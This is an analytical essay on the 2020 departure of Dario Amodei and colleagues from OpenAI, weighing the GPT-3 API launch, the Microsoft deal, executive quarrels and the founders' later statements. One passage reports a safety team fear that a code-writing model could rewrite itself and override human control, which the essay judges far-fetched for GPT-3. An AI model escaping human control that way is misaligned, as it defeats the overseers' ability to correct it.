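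The API undid much of this. Shevlane found that worldwide Google searches for "GPT-3" reached their 2020 peak in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper. He also collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to around 900 every three hours, not counting retweets, and the most popular tweets came from early API users who showed the model writing working software. This is good evidence that the product, not the paper, made GPT-3 famous. It is weaker evidence about what drew competitors' attention, because their researchers read papers whether or not the public is interested, though the executives who controlled their budgets were perhaps more likely to notice the excitement.

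The evidence is thinner for a second objection, which concerned computer code. SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that the safety team thought the API especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at generating code. The team reportedly feared that a model able to write effective programs could rewrite its own code and override human control. The guide is unreliable on details and, like some other summaries, wrongly calls Amodei the head of safety. *Gods and Demons* only partly supports its account. There, Hao lists code generation among the projects that OpenAI staff began as safety work and that later brought the company commercial success. People who study a capability for safety reasons probably do worry about it, but this doesn't show that they objected to the June launch.

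If someone did object in those terms, the fear was far-fetched for GPT-3. The model's abilities were stored in 175 billion numbers on OpenAI's servers, and it could not change them by writing text to a customer. Training a replacement would have required thousands of chips as well as a program. The worry makes more sense for later models, which might speed up AI research by doing some of the programming. That version is similar to the worry about a race.

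Misuse was the most public objection to releasing GPT-3. Amodei's case for waiting started from the dangers OpenAI had described with GPT-2, and the GPT-3 paper had set out the evidence on propaganda and bias. Outsiders also raised the objection, including Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who publicly criticized the model that summer over bias and safety. He worked for a rival and knew nothing of OpenAI's internal discussions, so his criticism shows that people were raising the objection in 2020, but not who raised it inside the company.

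The complaint that OpenAI had done too little testing also comes mainly from SuperSummary, which reports that Amodei and others thought the company was not taking enough care to make its larger models harmless. Whether they were right depends partly on whether the testing period is counted from the paper's publication or from when staff first had the model. Only two weeks separated the paper and the API, but the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out", Cameron told Shevlane, and staff had begun building an internal API for it in about January. They therefore had roughly five months to experiment before any outside developer could join the waiting list. That is a respectable period for finding known problems, but it is less convincing for a model whose abilities depended on what people thought to ask it, since a few hundred employees will think of fewer things than the public.

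### Replies from the other side

OpenAI publicly justified the launch by citing revenue, learning from real use and control over access. Cameron told Shevlane in an interview that the API had begun as a research tool, because the more colleagues tried the large models, the more the company discovered about them. People realized only later that it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI then had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and showing that it could do so would help its relationship with Microsoft.

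The word "slight" suggests that OpenAI had a good commercial reason to launch but could have afforded to wait. If the company had been close to running out of money in early 2020, a staff member explaining the origins of its first product would probably have put it more strongly, although one employee may not have known much about its finances.

In his reply to Pesenti, Altman defended the launch as a way to learn. Synced (2020) quotes him as saying that OpenAI shared the concern about bias and safety, which was a large part of why it was "starting off with a beta". He said OpenAI did not yet serve billions of users and wanted to learn from experience before it did. He also said that applications had to pass a safety review before going live. Synced published his comments on 4 August, so the review was in place at least six weeks before OpenAI revised its launch page to describe it. People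 who thought the controls too loose in June may have had less to object to by late summer.

Cameron's own story suggests an alternative that weakens the learning argument. If the internal API helped researchers discover what GPT-3 could do, OpenAI could have extended it to more outside researchers without advertising a product. That would have attracted less attention, as Amodei wanted.

Supporters of a launch could also fear that a rival would release a similar model first. The clearest evidence of this fear concerns the paper, whose months of delay Cameron described as a nervous wait because it would have been very damaging if someone else had published first. The same reasoning applies to a product. If a competitor is about to launch one anyway, OpenAI gains little lead time by holding back and loses customers and credit. But the argument is dangerous because every laboratory can make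 it, so each one releases early for fear of the others, without needing to know what they have.

Shevlane calls the API "a double-edged sword", and his distinction between the risk of misuse and the risk of a race to AGI explains much of the disagreement. For somebody mainly worried about misuse, the API improved on GPT-2's staged release because it gave OpenAI control over customers. Another interviewee from OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw it as "unfinished business from GPT-2". But that control did not reduce the attention the product attracted, which worried those who mainly feared a race. People in the safety group could therefore have disagreed about the launch even if they agreed on the facts about GPT-3.

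### What the dissenters got, and who decided

Amodei and his allies lost the argument over the product but still had considerable influence. OpenAI built the giant model he wanted, delayed the paper and published it quietly. It also kept the model on its own servers and admitted developers gradually. Those last two choices may not have been concessions, since a company that wants to charge for a model has good reason to keep control of it, and a new service usually starts with a limited number of customers.

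The safety team did not get a longer wait before the launch. According to SuperSummary, the team kept asking for tighter control of the product after June and was "largely overruled". Some of its requests may have succeeded, since OpenAI did publish stricter rules in September, but it isn't clear whether the team influenced them.

OpenAI's leaders made the decision. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* summarizes a 2025 interview in which Amodei said that he had led the GPT-3 project but that the company's leaders decided on release strategy. Hao likewise reports that the dissenters came to believe the launch had already been decided and that Altman had only appeared to consult them. Both accounts come from the losing side or people close to it, but they fit the public record, in which Brockman and Murati led the launch.

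Amodei, the vice president of research, had argued for holding the model back and lost. That defeat might have driven him out, as the deployment explanation holds, but the same events fit the governance explanation equally well. If he had believed that the leaders had weighed his arguments honestly and simply disagreed, he might have stayed and argued again over the next model.

### The charge that the safety group started the race

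Some critics who share the fear of AGI have little sympathy for the dissenters. They think the people who built GPT-3 and described it publicly did the damage, and that delaying the API by a few more months would have made little difference. Connor Leahy, a researcher who had made his own version of GPT-2 as a student, told Shevlane that serious researchers had previously regarded scaling as "a very silly thing to do". He thought OpenAI had destroyed a prejudice that had usefully slowed progress. He called GPT-3 "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever".

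Leahy blamed OpenAI as a whole, but much of his criticism applies to the people who left. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Five of its ten authors later went to Anthropic: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei. The GPT-3 paper, published in May, gave details of the model's design and training data. A competitor who read both would know what to build and have good reason to expect it to work.

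OpenAI did not have to publish its paper. Shevlane points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AGI, had decided in 2018 to publish less of its work, largely to avoid helping others build more capable systems. OpenAI's researchers delayed their paper and made it dull, but still released it. Cameron admitted that a delay of a few months "doesn't really count".

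Departing staff also took ideas to rivals. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in the safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI on the benefits of scaling up language models. The case for scaling had therefore reached at least one major rival, through a former member of the safety group, eight months before the API existed. A strategy based on lead time works only if staff stay or keep quiet after they leave, and AI researchers change employers often.

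Not all of the group's members wanted to protect OpenAI's lead. Shevlane notes that Jack Clark urged governments to pay for academics to train very large models. If the academics then published the models, as they usually do, anyone could have used them without going through a company's controls. Clark had other reasons for the proposal, but it fits poorly with a plan to keep such models scarce.

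Hao rejects one of the defences, that somebody else would soon have scaled up language models anyway. She found that other companies and investors, in Silicon Valley as well as China, did not invest heavily in scaling until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and she attributes OpenAI's willingness to go first to its unusual funding and Altman's ambition. This suggests that Amodei and his colleagues made scaling happen sooner, though it doesn't prove that nobody else would have done it by, say, 2024.

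Another defence is that starting early makes later progress less abrupt. If researchers refrain from building large models while chips grow cheaper and more plentiful, someone may eventually use all that hardware at once and produce a sudden jump in ability. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Christiano, OpenAI's former alignment lead, has written that the argument was fairly common there in the early days. He thinks the effect was real and probably outweighed the good that safety researchers would have done with a few more years. He had taken part in the work he was judging, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure either side of the comparison. The argument is also hard to reconcile with holding models back, because a powerful model kept secret may itself bring a sudden change when it is released.

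The third defence is that researchers needed strong models to learn how to make them safe. This was Amodei's original reason for enlarging models, and it best explains why he wanted to build GPT-3 but not sell it. Critics can reply that OpenAI didn't need to tell its competitors how to build strong models.

Most of the future founders had put their names to the GPT-3 paper two weeks before the API launched, so they had already accepted that rivals would learn how OpenAI had made the model. The dissenters could still have sincerely believed that building and publishing GPT-3 was worth the risk and that selling it so soon was not. But they could plausibly have objected only to the additional publicity and proof of demand that a product would bring.

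Hao's finding about ChatGPT also affects that objection. She thinks GPT-3 strengthened a trend toward larger models, but if the largest investments did not come until late 2022, neither the paper nor the API started the race on its own. The critics may have overstated the harm of the paper, and Amodei the harm of the API. He could not have known that in June 2020, and he decided to leave that winter based only on his fears.

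## Reporting on the Microsoft deal, authority and trust

By the time OpenAI's executives argued over releasing GPT-3, some of them had been quarrelling for about three years. Hagey and Jin give the fullest account with dates of those quarrels in To Vima. They don't say who told them which story. When their article appeared in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds over military work and preparing to sell shares to the public, so people on each side had new reasons to make the other look bad. But several of the stories embarrass Amodei and several embarrass Altman or Brockman, so the reporters probably had sources on both sides.

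### Layoffs, governments and conflicting promises

The first disagreement in their account dates from early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. He, Brockman and Karnofsky were debating in the San Francisco house that the Amodeis and Karnofsky shared. Brockman thought that people building a technology this important had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Four years later, each man leaned the same way over GPT-3 as he had in 2016. Amodei wanted to hold the model back, and Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile. This consistency makes it more likely that Amodei's case for waiting was sincere. However, Brockman only came to see the exchange as important years later, and he may remember it as neater than it was.

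In 2017 a project called Universe, which trained programs to play games and use computers, was going badly. Musk, then OpenAI's main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders, proposing that OpenAI help AI companies coordinate with one another and eventually with the US government, as a step toward an international arrangement for advanced AI. This gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman suggested the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Those powers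 include Russia and China, and Amodei considered the idea close to treason. According to Hagey and Jin, people at OpenAI discussed it only briefly, but Amodei thought about quitting.

He therefore considered leaving more than two years before GPT-3 existed. He objected to selling a dangerous technology to the wrong buyers, so his worries about deployment also predated GPT-3.

Musk left in early 2018 and Altman stepped in to lead. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. At a later meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

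The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can have the power to fire a chief executive without running the company day to day. But Amodei had asked for the condition because he didn't want Brockman and Sutskever to have the final say, and the power to fire the chief executive comes close to that. He also learned of that power by accident. If the story is accurate, Altman gave each side the assurance it wanted without telling either about the other's.

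### Brockman and the language project

After Radford's first GPT model, Brockman wanted to work on language models. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him away from them. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with Radford, told Brockman he couldn't join. When Altman asked her whether they could find some arrangement, she offered to give up her role rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay.

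At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei then went through his reasons for excluding Brockman. One was that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. Hagey and Jin write that Radford was mortified to have his preferences used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

No one in this story objects to Brockman on safety grounds, and the story is among the best evidence that the dispute was about power and credit. Still, the Amodeis might have cared about safety and thought they needed control of the project to protect it. They also got their way only on the research, and Brockman later helped launch the product that OpenAI built on the model.

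Other grievances were about recognition. Amodei told people that Altman played down his work. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei learned only by asking that Brockman and Altman were about to meet former President Barack Obama. He was angry that they had left him out, a grievance with no obvious connection to the safety of GPT-3.

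### From the promotion to the peer reviews

In November 2019 Altman wrote to the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research. He said Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

This email is stronger evidence than the memories around it because Altman wrote it at the time, although it gives only his version of the agreement. It shows that credit mattered enough for the chief executive to negotiate over it and inform the board. It also suggests that Altman already regarded Amodei as someone who disparaged his colleagues' plans. Some months later, Amodei had doubts about the API, which others wanted to bet on. It is unclear whether the agreement covered safety objections to releasing a model, but Altman could have read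 it that way.

The truce lasted a few months. Altman then summoned Dario and Daniela Amodei to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela called her into the room. The executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

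If this happened as Hagey and Jin describe, it would have damaged trust more than any dispute over titles, because the Amodeis would have heard Altman deny his own words within minutes. The executive may have complained to Altman in confidence and not wanted to admit it in front of the Amodeis. That would explain her answer, but not his denial that he had named her.

By March 2020 relations were so poor that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown it to Altman in advance, and Altman had called it "tough but fair". She answered it point by point, and the fight grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

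It is unclear which procedures Brockman meant. He may have been complaining about hiring forms, which would make this an ordinary office quarrel, or about checks on what OpenAI could release, in which case a dispute over safety had turned into one about her character.

### How much the dates can settle

All of these conflicts came before OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020, so they rule out the simplest form of the deployment explanation, in which executives worked well together until they disagreed about selling GPT-3.

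The launch may still have mattered. Amodei stayed after every one of these fights, including the one in 2017 that made him think of quitting, and resigned only after the launch, which could have been one disagreement too many. But he also had a reason to stay despite the fights until the middle of 2020, because he was leading the research on the largest language model anyone had built. He might have left once it was finished whether or not OpenAI sold it.

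Some of the fights overlapped with work on the product. Shevlane's interviewee at OpenAI said staff began building an internal API in about January 2020. The accusation of plotting and the peer reviews date from roughly the same months, so arguments about what to do with GPT-3 may already have been worsening the conflict. Hagey and Jin don't report what the alleged negative feedback to the board was about.

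Reporters who ask about a rift will also hear more about shouting matches than about years of mild frustration over research budgets. The reported quarrels mostly involve the Amodeis, Altman and Brockman. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown hardly appear in them, so the quarrels alone can't explain why about a dozen people left.

### What worried people about the Microsoft deal

Microsoft's July 2019 investment affected more of the staff than the fights over titles did. The earliest report to connect the investment with the departures appeared in the Financial Times on 28 May 2021. In *Anthropic AI*, a page of working notes, Matuschak quotes the newspaper as saying the split followed "differences over the group's direction" after the investment. The newspaper attributed this to two people familiar with the split.

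Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI industry based on more than 80 interviews, that Amodei was unhappy because he thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Hao, in *Gods and Demons*, instead emphasizes Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal," writing that it alarmed Amodei and that he saw such behavior as a possible danger to humanity rather than ordinary business tactics.

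If Altman had shown everyone the contract, people who objected to secrecy might have accepted it, but people who objected to commerce would still have disliked the deal. Amodei had good reason to want Microsoft's money, because it came with the supercomputer he planned to use for GPT-3. His own field of research had also helped to secure that money. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft until April 2019, when a small group of OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2 and won him over just enough.

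Amodei then stayed for another 17 months, so dislike of the investment is a weak explanation on its own for his leaving. The complaint about secrecy fits the delay better, since people can learn of a promise long after it was made.

Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed the exact terms of their deal. OpenAI's public description of it was reassuring. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse a licence that conflicted with its mission. Microsoft held a significant minority stake in the business. It was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

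The public terms suggest why safety staff could still have feared that OpenAI would lose the ability to withhold an unsafe model. Suppose that a few years later OpenAI's researchers find that a new model gives dangerous help to hackers, and they ask the company to hold it back for a year. If OpenAI has made no promises to anyone, it can agree and lose only its own sales. But if Altman has promised Microsoft access to the model, OpenAI must break the promise or persuade Microsoft to waive it.

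Brockman's "option" would avoid that problem, but only if Altman had promised nothing more in private. Even then, OpenAI might find the option hard to use. It had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, so it depended on Microsoft for the computers it would use to train its next model. It would also need more money, and Microsoft was an obvious source. If OpenAI refused to hand over one model, Microsoft might be less willing to pay for another.

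Excluding AGI from what Microsoft could license also did little to help. A model can be dangerous without being able to do most human jobs, and OpenAI could still license such a model.

There are reasonable replies to all this. A contract can include exceptions for safety, and a large company with a reputation to protect might want a dangerous model withheld as much as OpenAI's researchers did. The fear also depended on details that few employees would have known. (Court filings later described by GeekWire show that Microsoft received a commercial licence and an effective veto over major corporate decisions.)

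The governance and deployment explanations overlap here. Whether OpenAI could hold back a future model depended on what its leaders had promised, and the staff had to rely on those leaders to tell them what they had promised. Someone could have thought GPT-3 fairly harmless and still been alarmed by how OpenAI came to sell it, because the same people would decide what to do with much more capable models.

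### The claim that consultation was a sham

Hao reports that Amodei and others in his circle complained to individual board members about Altman. They said he had settled each decision about the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 in advance, while leading the dissenters to believe they had a real say until it was too late to change course. They thought this way of running a company could one day be catastrophic. According to people around them, the Amodeis called his tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

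This claim is difficult to check from outside. To the losing side, a chief executive who listens to an objection and rejects it looks much the same as one who had made up his mind before the meeting. The best evidence would be a dated commitment, such as a promise Altman made to Microsoft or a customer before asking his colleagues for their views. OpenAI did build an internal API months before June and let several companies try it, but firms often prepare products they haven't decided to launch.

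Altman had also given way to Amodei several times. He had kept Brockman off the language project, granted the promotion and backed the plan to train GPT-3 on as many chips as possible. Amodei had influence over research and his own position, but he seems to have had much less over deals and products, which were the subject of his complaint.

The story of the two promises in 2018 resembles Hao's account, since in both cases people left a conversation with Altman believing what they wanted to hear. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers Hao's book and Hagey's biography of Altman, quotes a former colleague from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, who called him moral but "conflict avoidant" and said he sometimes moved so quickly that he broke trust. If Altman agreed with people to avoid arguments, he may not have planned to mislead them. Either way, a safety researcher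 who needs to know whether he will hold back a dangerous model can't rely on his word.

People with no stake in Anthropic have made similar complaints. Transformer reports from Hagey's book that senior managers at Altman's first company, Loopt, told its board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. Before the board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, Murati reportedly said that he would tell people whatever got them to do what he wanted. Fortune (2025) also names Murati and Sutskever among the executives who questioned whether he was suited to the job. Both had stayed at OpenAI when the Amodeis left, and Murati had led the API launch. (Sutskever has since testified about that period.)

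These complaints make it more likely that the Amodeis were reacting to something real and not just to losing an argument. They can't show what Altman told anyone about Microsoft in 2019 or GPT-3 in 2020, and they may also have influenced how people remember those years. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid, and the reports by Hao, by Hagey and Jin, and by Metz and colleagues all appeared afterwards. In 2021, the Financial Times' sources spoke of the company's direction, not Altman's honesty, at least in the sentence Matuschak quotes.

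### Complaint or coup

Citing five people familiar with the matter, Metz and colleagues write that Amodei and other researchers tried to get the board to push Altman out and left after they failed. Hao's account is more limited, describing talks with individual directors about Altman's behavior. Hagey and Jin report that when Altman accused the Amodeis in early 2020 of organizing negative feedback to the board, they denied it.

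All three reports could be accurate. The denial was about encouraging colleagues to complain, and the Amodeis may have approached directors themselves, or done so later in the year. Metz and colleagues give no date for the attempt. The denial may also have been untrue, or some of the five people may have regarded any serious complaint about a chief executive as an attempt to remove him.

Employees who distrust a chief executive have few people to turn to except the board, whose job is to supervise him. But Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board while married to Daniela Amodei, so the family had an unusually close connection to the directors. Altman might well have seen a plot in conversations that the Amodeis thought legitimate.

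If they did ask the board to replace him, that would be strong evidence for the governance explanation, since it would mean they hoped to stay at OpenAI under someone else. It wouldn't rule out ambition, because Metz and colleagues don't report whom the group wanted as chief executive, and Amodei would have been an obvious candidate.

### Leaving together and leaving soon

Hao reports that Amodei first raised the idea of a new company with Jared Kaplan, a friend from graduate school and former roommate who worked part time at OpenAI. Amodei then spoke to his sister, to Clark and to a small group of researchers and engineers who shared his views on safety. He asked whether they needed to keep fighting for better safety practices at OpenAI or could pursue their own plan elsewhere. After several discussions, they concluded that if they were going to leave, they had to do it immediately.

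The hurry came from the scaling laws. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the requirements for training the best models would keep "going up and up and up", and added, "we're on a clock, you know?" A new company has to raise enough money to train a model that can compete with the best ones. If the cost of those models grows faster than the sums investors will give to newcomers, there is a date after which no newcomer can catch up. In a simple version, where the money available stays the same:

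years left = log(money a newcomer can raise ÷ cost of the leading model today) ÷ log(factor by which that cost grows each year)

One estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million, and Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million, about ten times as much. If the cost of training a leading model had grown tenfold a year, a single training run would have cost as much as the whole round after one year, or after about two years at threefold growth. These growth rates are only illustrations, and paying salaries would have shortened the time. Investors later became more generous, but nobody could count on that in 2020.

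This argument explains the timing of the group's departure that winter better than their reasons for wanting to leave. People can put up with a bad relationship for years if they expect to have the same choice later, but the group thought they wouldn't. The cost of models may therefore explain why they left within months of the API launch, even if the launch was not their main grievance.

The argument also shows that they intended from the start to train large models. A group that wanted only to study existing systems or advise governments would have been under much less time pressure. This intention fits poorly with the deployment explanation, because Amodei had wanted OpenAI to keep a long lead over its rivals and was now about to create another rival. He may no longer have trusted OpenAI to use its lead for safety work, since on his reasoning a lead has little value if the company with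 the lead sells the model within weeks of announcing it. Or he may have wanted to run a laboratory himself.

One or two people leaving alone could not have built a competitor. Training a model like GPT-3 takes specialists who can collect the data, keep thousands of chips working in step and predict what a larger model will do, and the group included all of these. Each person's choice therefore depended on the others', and a researcher with no strong opinion of Altman might have left because the colleagues he most wanted to work with were leaving. So the number of people who left is a poor measure of how many distrusted Altman or opposed the API.

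### Two conditions for staying

Late in 2020 Daniela Amodei led the negotiations with the lawyers over the group's exit. Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Hagey and Jin write that Dario would stay only if he could report directly to the board. He also said he couldn't work with Brockman.

A year earlier, Amodei had accepted a promotion on the terms that he would report to Altman, but now he wanted to stop reporting to him. Possible causes of the change include the accusation of plotting, the peer reviews, the API and the exclusive licence to Microsoft. Loss of trust in Altman fits the change most directly. But GPT-3 had also made Amodei more valuable to OpenAI and to any investor who might back him elsewhere, so he may also have asked for more authority because he could expect to get it.

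Amodei's objection to Brockman was at least two years old. It was also hard to combine with his other condition, that he report to the board, because Brockman was its chairman. Unless Brockman gave up that post, Amodei would have reported to a board led by a man he said he couldn't work with, so Altman could hardly have met both conditions without pushing aside a co-founder.

Neither condition, as reported, mentions GPT-3, customers, Microsoft or the budget for safety research. If the early sale of GPT-3 had been the main problem, Amodei would probably have asked for a rule about releasing models, such as a waiting period or a veto for safety staff. But he may have thought access to the board would let him stop a release. He may also have made demands he expected Altman to refuse, because the group was already arranging to leave. If so, his conditions are weaker evidence of his concerns than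 a real offer to stay would be.

Hao thinks the disagreement over safety was real and that the split was also about power. In her view, Amodei wanted more control over AI development so that he could pursue it according to his own values. On this account, his desire for authority is hard to separate from his concern for safety, since a person who believes that the wrong leader could cause a disaster will usually want to lead.

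### The memo on market and public-good companies

During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo describing two kinds of AI company. Market companies expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI, and he counted OpenAI as one. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities that AGI would bring. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Hagey and Jin don't explain whether the percentages referred to staff, spending or something else.

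The memo supports the safety-priority explanation better than any other document reported from those weeks. In it, Amodei described what a company should mainly be for, and by his standard OpenAI had the balance wrong. The memo also fits OpenAI's farewell notice, which predicted that the new project would concentrate on research more than on products. But he reserved a quarter of the ideal company for the market, so he can't have objected on principle to selling access to a model like GPT-3.

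Amodei wrote the memo when he had decided to leave or was close to deciding, and he had colleagues to persuade and a company to plan. People in that position tend to describe a split as a difference of principle. The memo reflects what he wanted to build and how he wanted others to understand it, while his conditions for staying were about whom he would answer to and work with. Both date from the end of 2020, so there is no good reason to treat one as his real motive and the other as a cover.

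AI Business found that Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021, five weeks after OpenAI announced Amodei's departure. It was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a business that may make profits for its owners while pursuing a stated public benefit. Such a company must report to its stockholders on that benefit every other year, but no outsider has to audit what it reports. This legal form did not require a 75/25 split, so the founders would have to keep to it by choice.

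## What the participants have said in public since

In a memo he wrote during his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei described the split as a disagreement about what an AI company is for. He explained it similarly in his early interviews and didn't attack OpenAI. By 2026 he was saying that he had left because he couldn't trust the people who ran it. Anthropic's founders have often talked about GPT-3, mostly with pride, but have hardly mentioned when OpenAI began selling it.

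### A research bet

When Anthropic announced its first large funding round, Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) noted that OpenAI described itself as a "research and deployment" company, while Anthropic chose "safety and research".

The Amodeis explained their departure at length in a March 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela says that seven people moved over together from OpenAI to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI safety. Dario adds that they had already been making this bet inside a larger organization. They expected larger models to be a big part of the path to AGI and thought safety research had to take that into account. Eventually they decided it would be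 better to have an organization that "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind".

A laboratory's strategic decisions include what it sells and when, so his answer is consistent with a dispute over GPT-3. But neither of them complained about any particular decision. Dario brought up GPT-3 as the best-known example of a large language model, one "which we helped build".

When the interviewer asked about races between laboratories, he said Anthropic shouldn't try to "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models". That fits his reported wish to hold GPT-3 back, though he was stating Anthropic's policy and didn't mention OpenAI's launch.

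In July 2023 the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Dario Amodei on stage why he had left OpenAI. According to the transcript in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said a group there had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, with "almost no end to this", and that scaling wouldn't give models good values, so they needed safety work as well. He spoke of trust only among the people leaving, who he said "really trusted each other and wanted to work together".

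The founders may have had reasons to be polite. In September 2026 The Atlantic published an account of the split by Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people for a book. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, describes exit talks that the group code-named "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees Amodei could take, how long they would refrain from recruiting each other's staff, whether the group could keep internal research, and whether either side could criticize the other in public. It is unclear what they agreed about public criticism. If the founders promised to avoid it, the mild interviews of 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence of what they thought.

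### "I was involved in commercialization"

Amodei rejected two popular explanations in November 2024, when Lex Fridman asked him why he had left. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he called it "false" that the group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, though he recalled many discussions about how to do the deal. He also denied that they left because they disliked commercialization. He said they had built the model that OpenAI commercialized, and "I was involved in commercialization". He cared about how a company went about it. He wanted a cautious and honest approach, and he didn't want safety to be "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

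These denials are hard to reconcile with some of the reporting. Metz and colleagues reported that he had disliked the Microsoft deal for its commercial effect. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another Chinese summary of Roose's article, reports that he resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI and thought it betrayed the founders' promise to work without needing a financial return. He could have disliked the turn to products but left for other reasons. He may also have come to object less to commerce once he had a company to finance. By the time he spoke to Fridman, Anthropic was selling its own model, Claude.

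His answer about Microsoft is easier to believe. According to 龙, Amodei fought during the negotiations to protect the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it. The most likely way to keep that promise was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a sale. Altman told him Microsoft wouldn't agree. Amodei could have fought hard over that clause and still wanted Microsoft's money and supercomputer.

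Dario Amodei's denial about commercialization doesn't rule out that he thought OpenAI sold GPT-3 too soon, since he could have thought so without objecting to sales in general. His part in the work doesn't prove that he approved of the date either, because a vice president may help launch a product after losing an argument about when to launch it. Still, Fridman gave him an easy opportunity to say that GPT-3 went on sale too early, and he didn't take it.

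Elsewhere in the interview he defended an early release by Anthropic, which had recently given Claude the ability to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. He admitted Claude often misclicked, and said this was one reason Anthropic had offered the feature through an API before giving it to consumers. He added that "releasing the model while the capabilities are still limited is very helpful" for learning how to prevent abuse. OpenAI had defended the launch of GPT-3 with almost the same arguments.

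This may mean he never rejected those arguments. But in 2020 he reportedly argued for waiting because publicity would shorten OpenAI's lead. By 2024 several companies were openly competing to build large models, so keeping quiet about one would no longer have gained much time. He could have opposed the launch of GPT-3 and supported this one without changing his principles.

Amodei told Fridman that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He thought people who disagreed should leave with colleagues they trusted and build a company good enough for others to copy. In his view, this changes a company's behavior much more than arguing with its leaders "if they're your boss". Someone who had lost many arguments on any subject could give this reason for leaving, as would someone who wanted to be in charge.

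### The founders' joint conversation

In late 2024 Anthropic published a video in which its seven co-founders discussed how the company began. The transcript has no speaker labels, but some founders can be recognized from details of their lives.

Several of the founders described starting the company as an obligation. One said "None of us wanted to found a company" and called it their duty. Jared Kaplan, identifiable because the speaker had been a physics professor, said he wanted to work with people he trusted on an institution that would help AI go well, but that he would never recommend founding a company. Judging from a later speaker's reply, it was Daniela Amodei who said they couldn't "keep doing what we were doing at the place we were doing it".

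One founder cited GPT-3 as a reason for urgency, saying that with it and the scaling laws, "we could see it in front of us in 2020", and that they would soon have reached a point of no return. This matches what a person who left told Hao about being "on a clock". In both accounts, they were alarmed by how well GPT-3 worked and what would follow it.

They talked about the release of GPT-2. One founder remembered it fondly as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" they had done together, and thought of Anthropic as a larger one. They came closest to discussing the sale of GPT-3 in a story about Daniela Amodei. Towards the end of their time at OpenAI, after GPT-3, she asked her colleagues whether they had heard of trust and safety, the industry's name for teams that deal with abuse of a product. She had run such teams at Stripe and considered this routine work good practice for when the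 stakes would be higher. Her suggestion supports her brother's claim that the group helped with commercialization, because a company needs such a team only if it has users.

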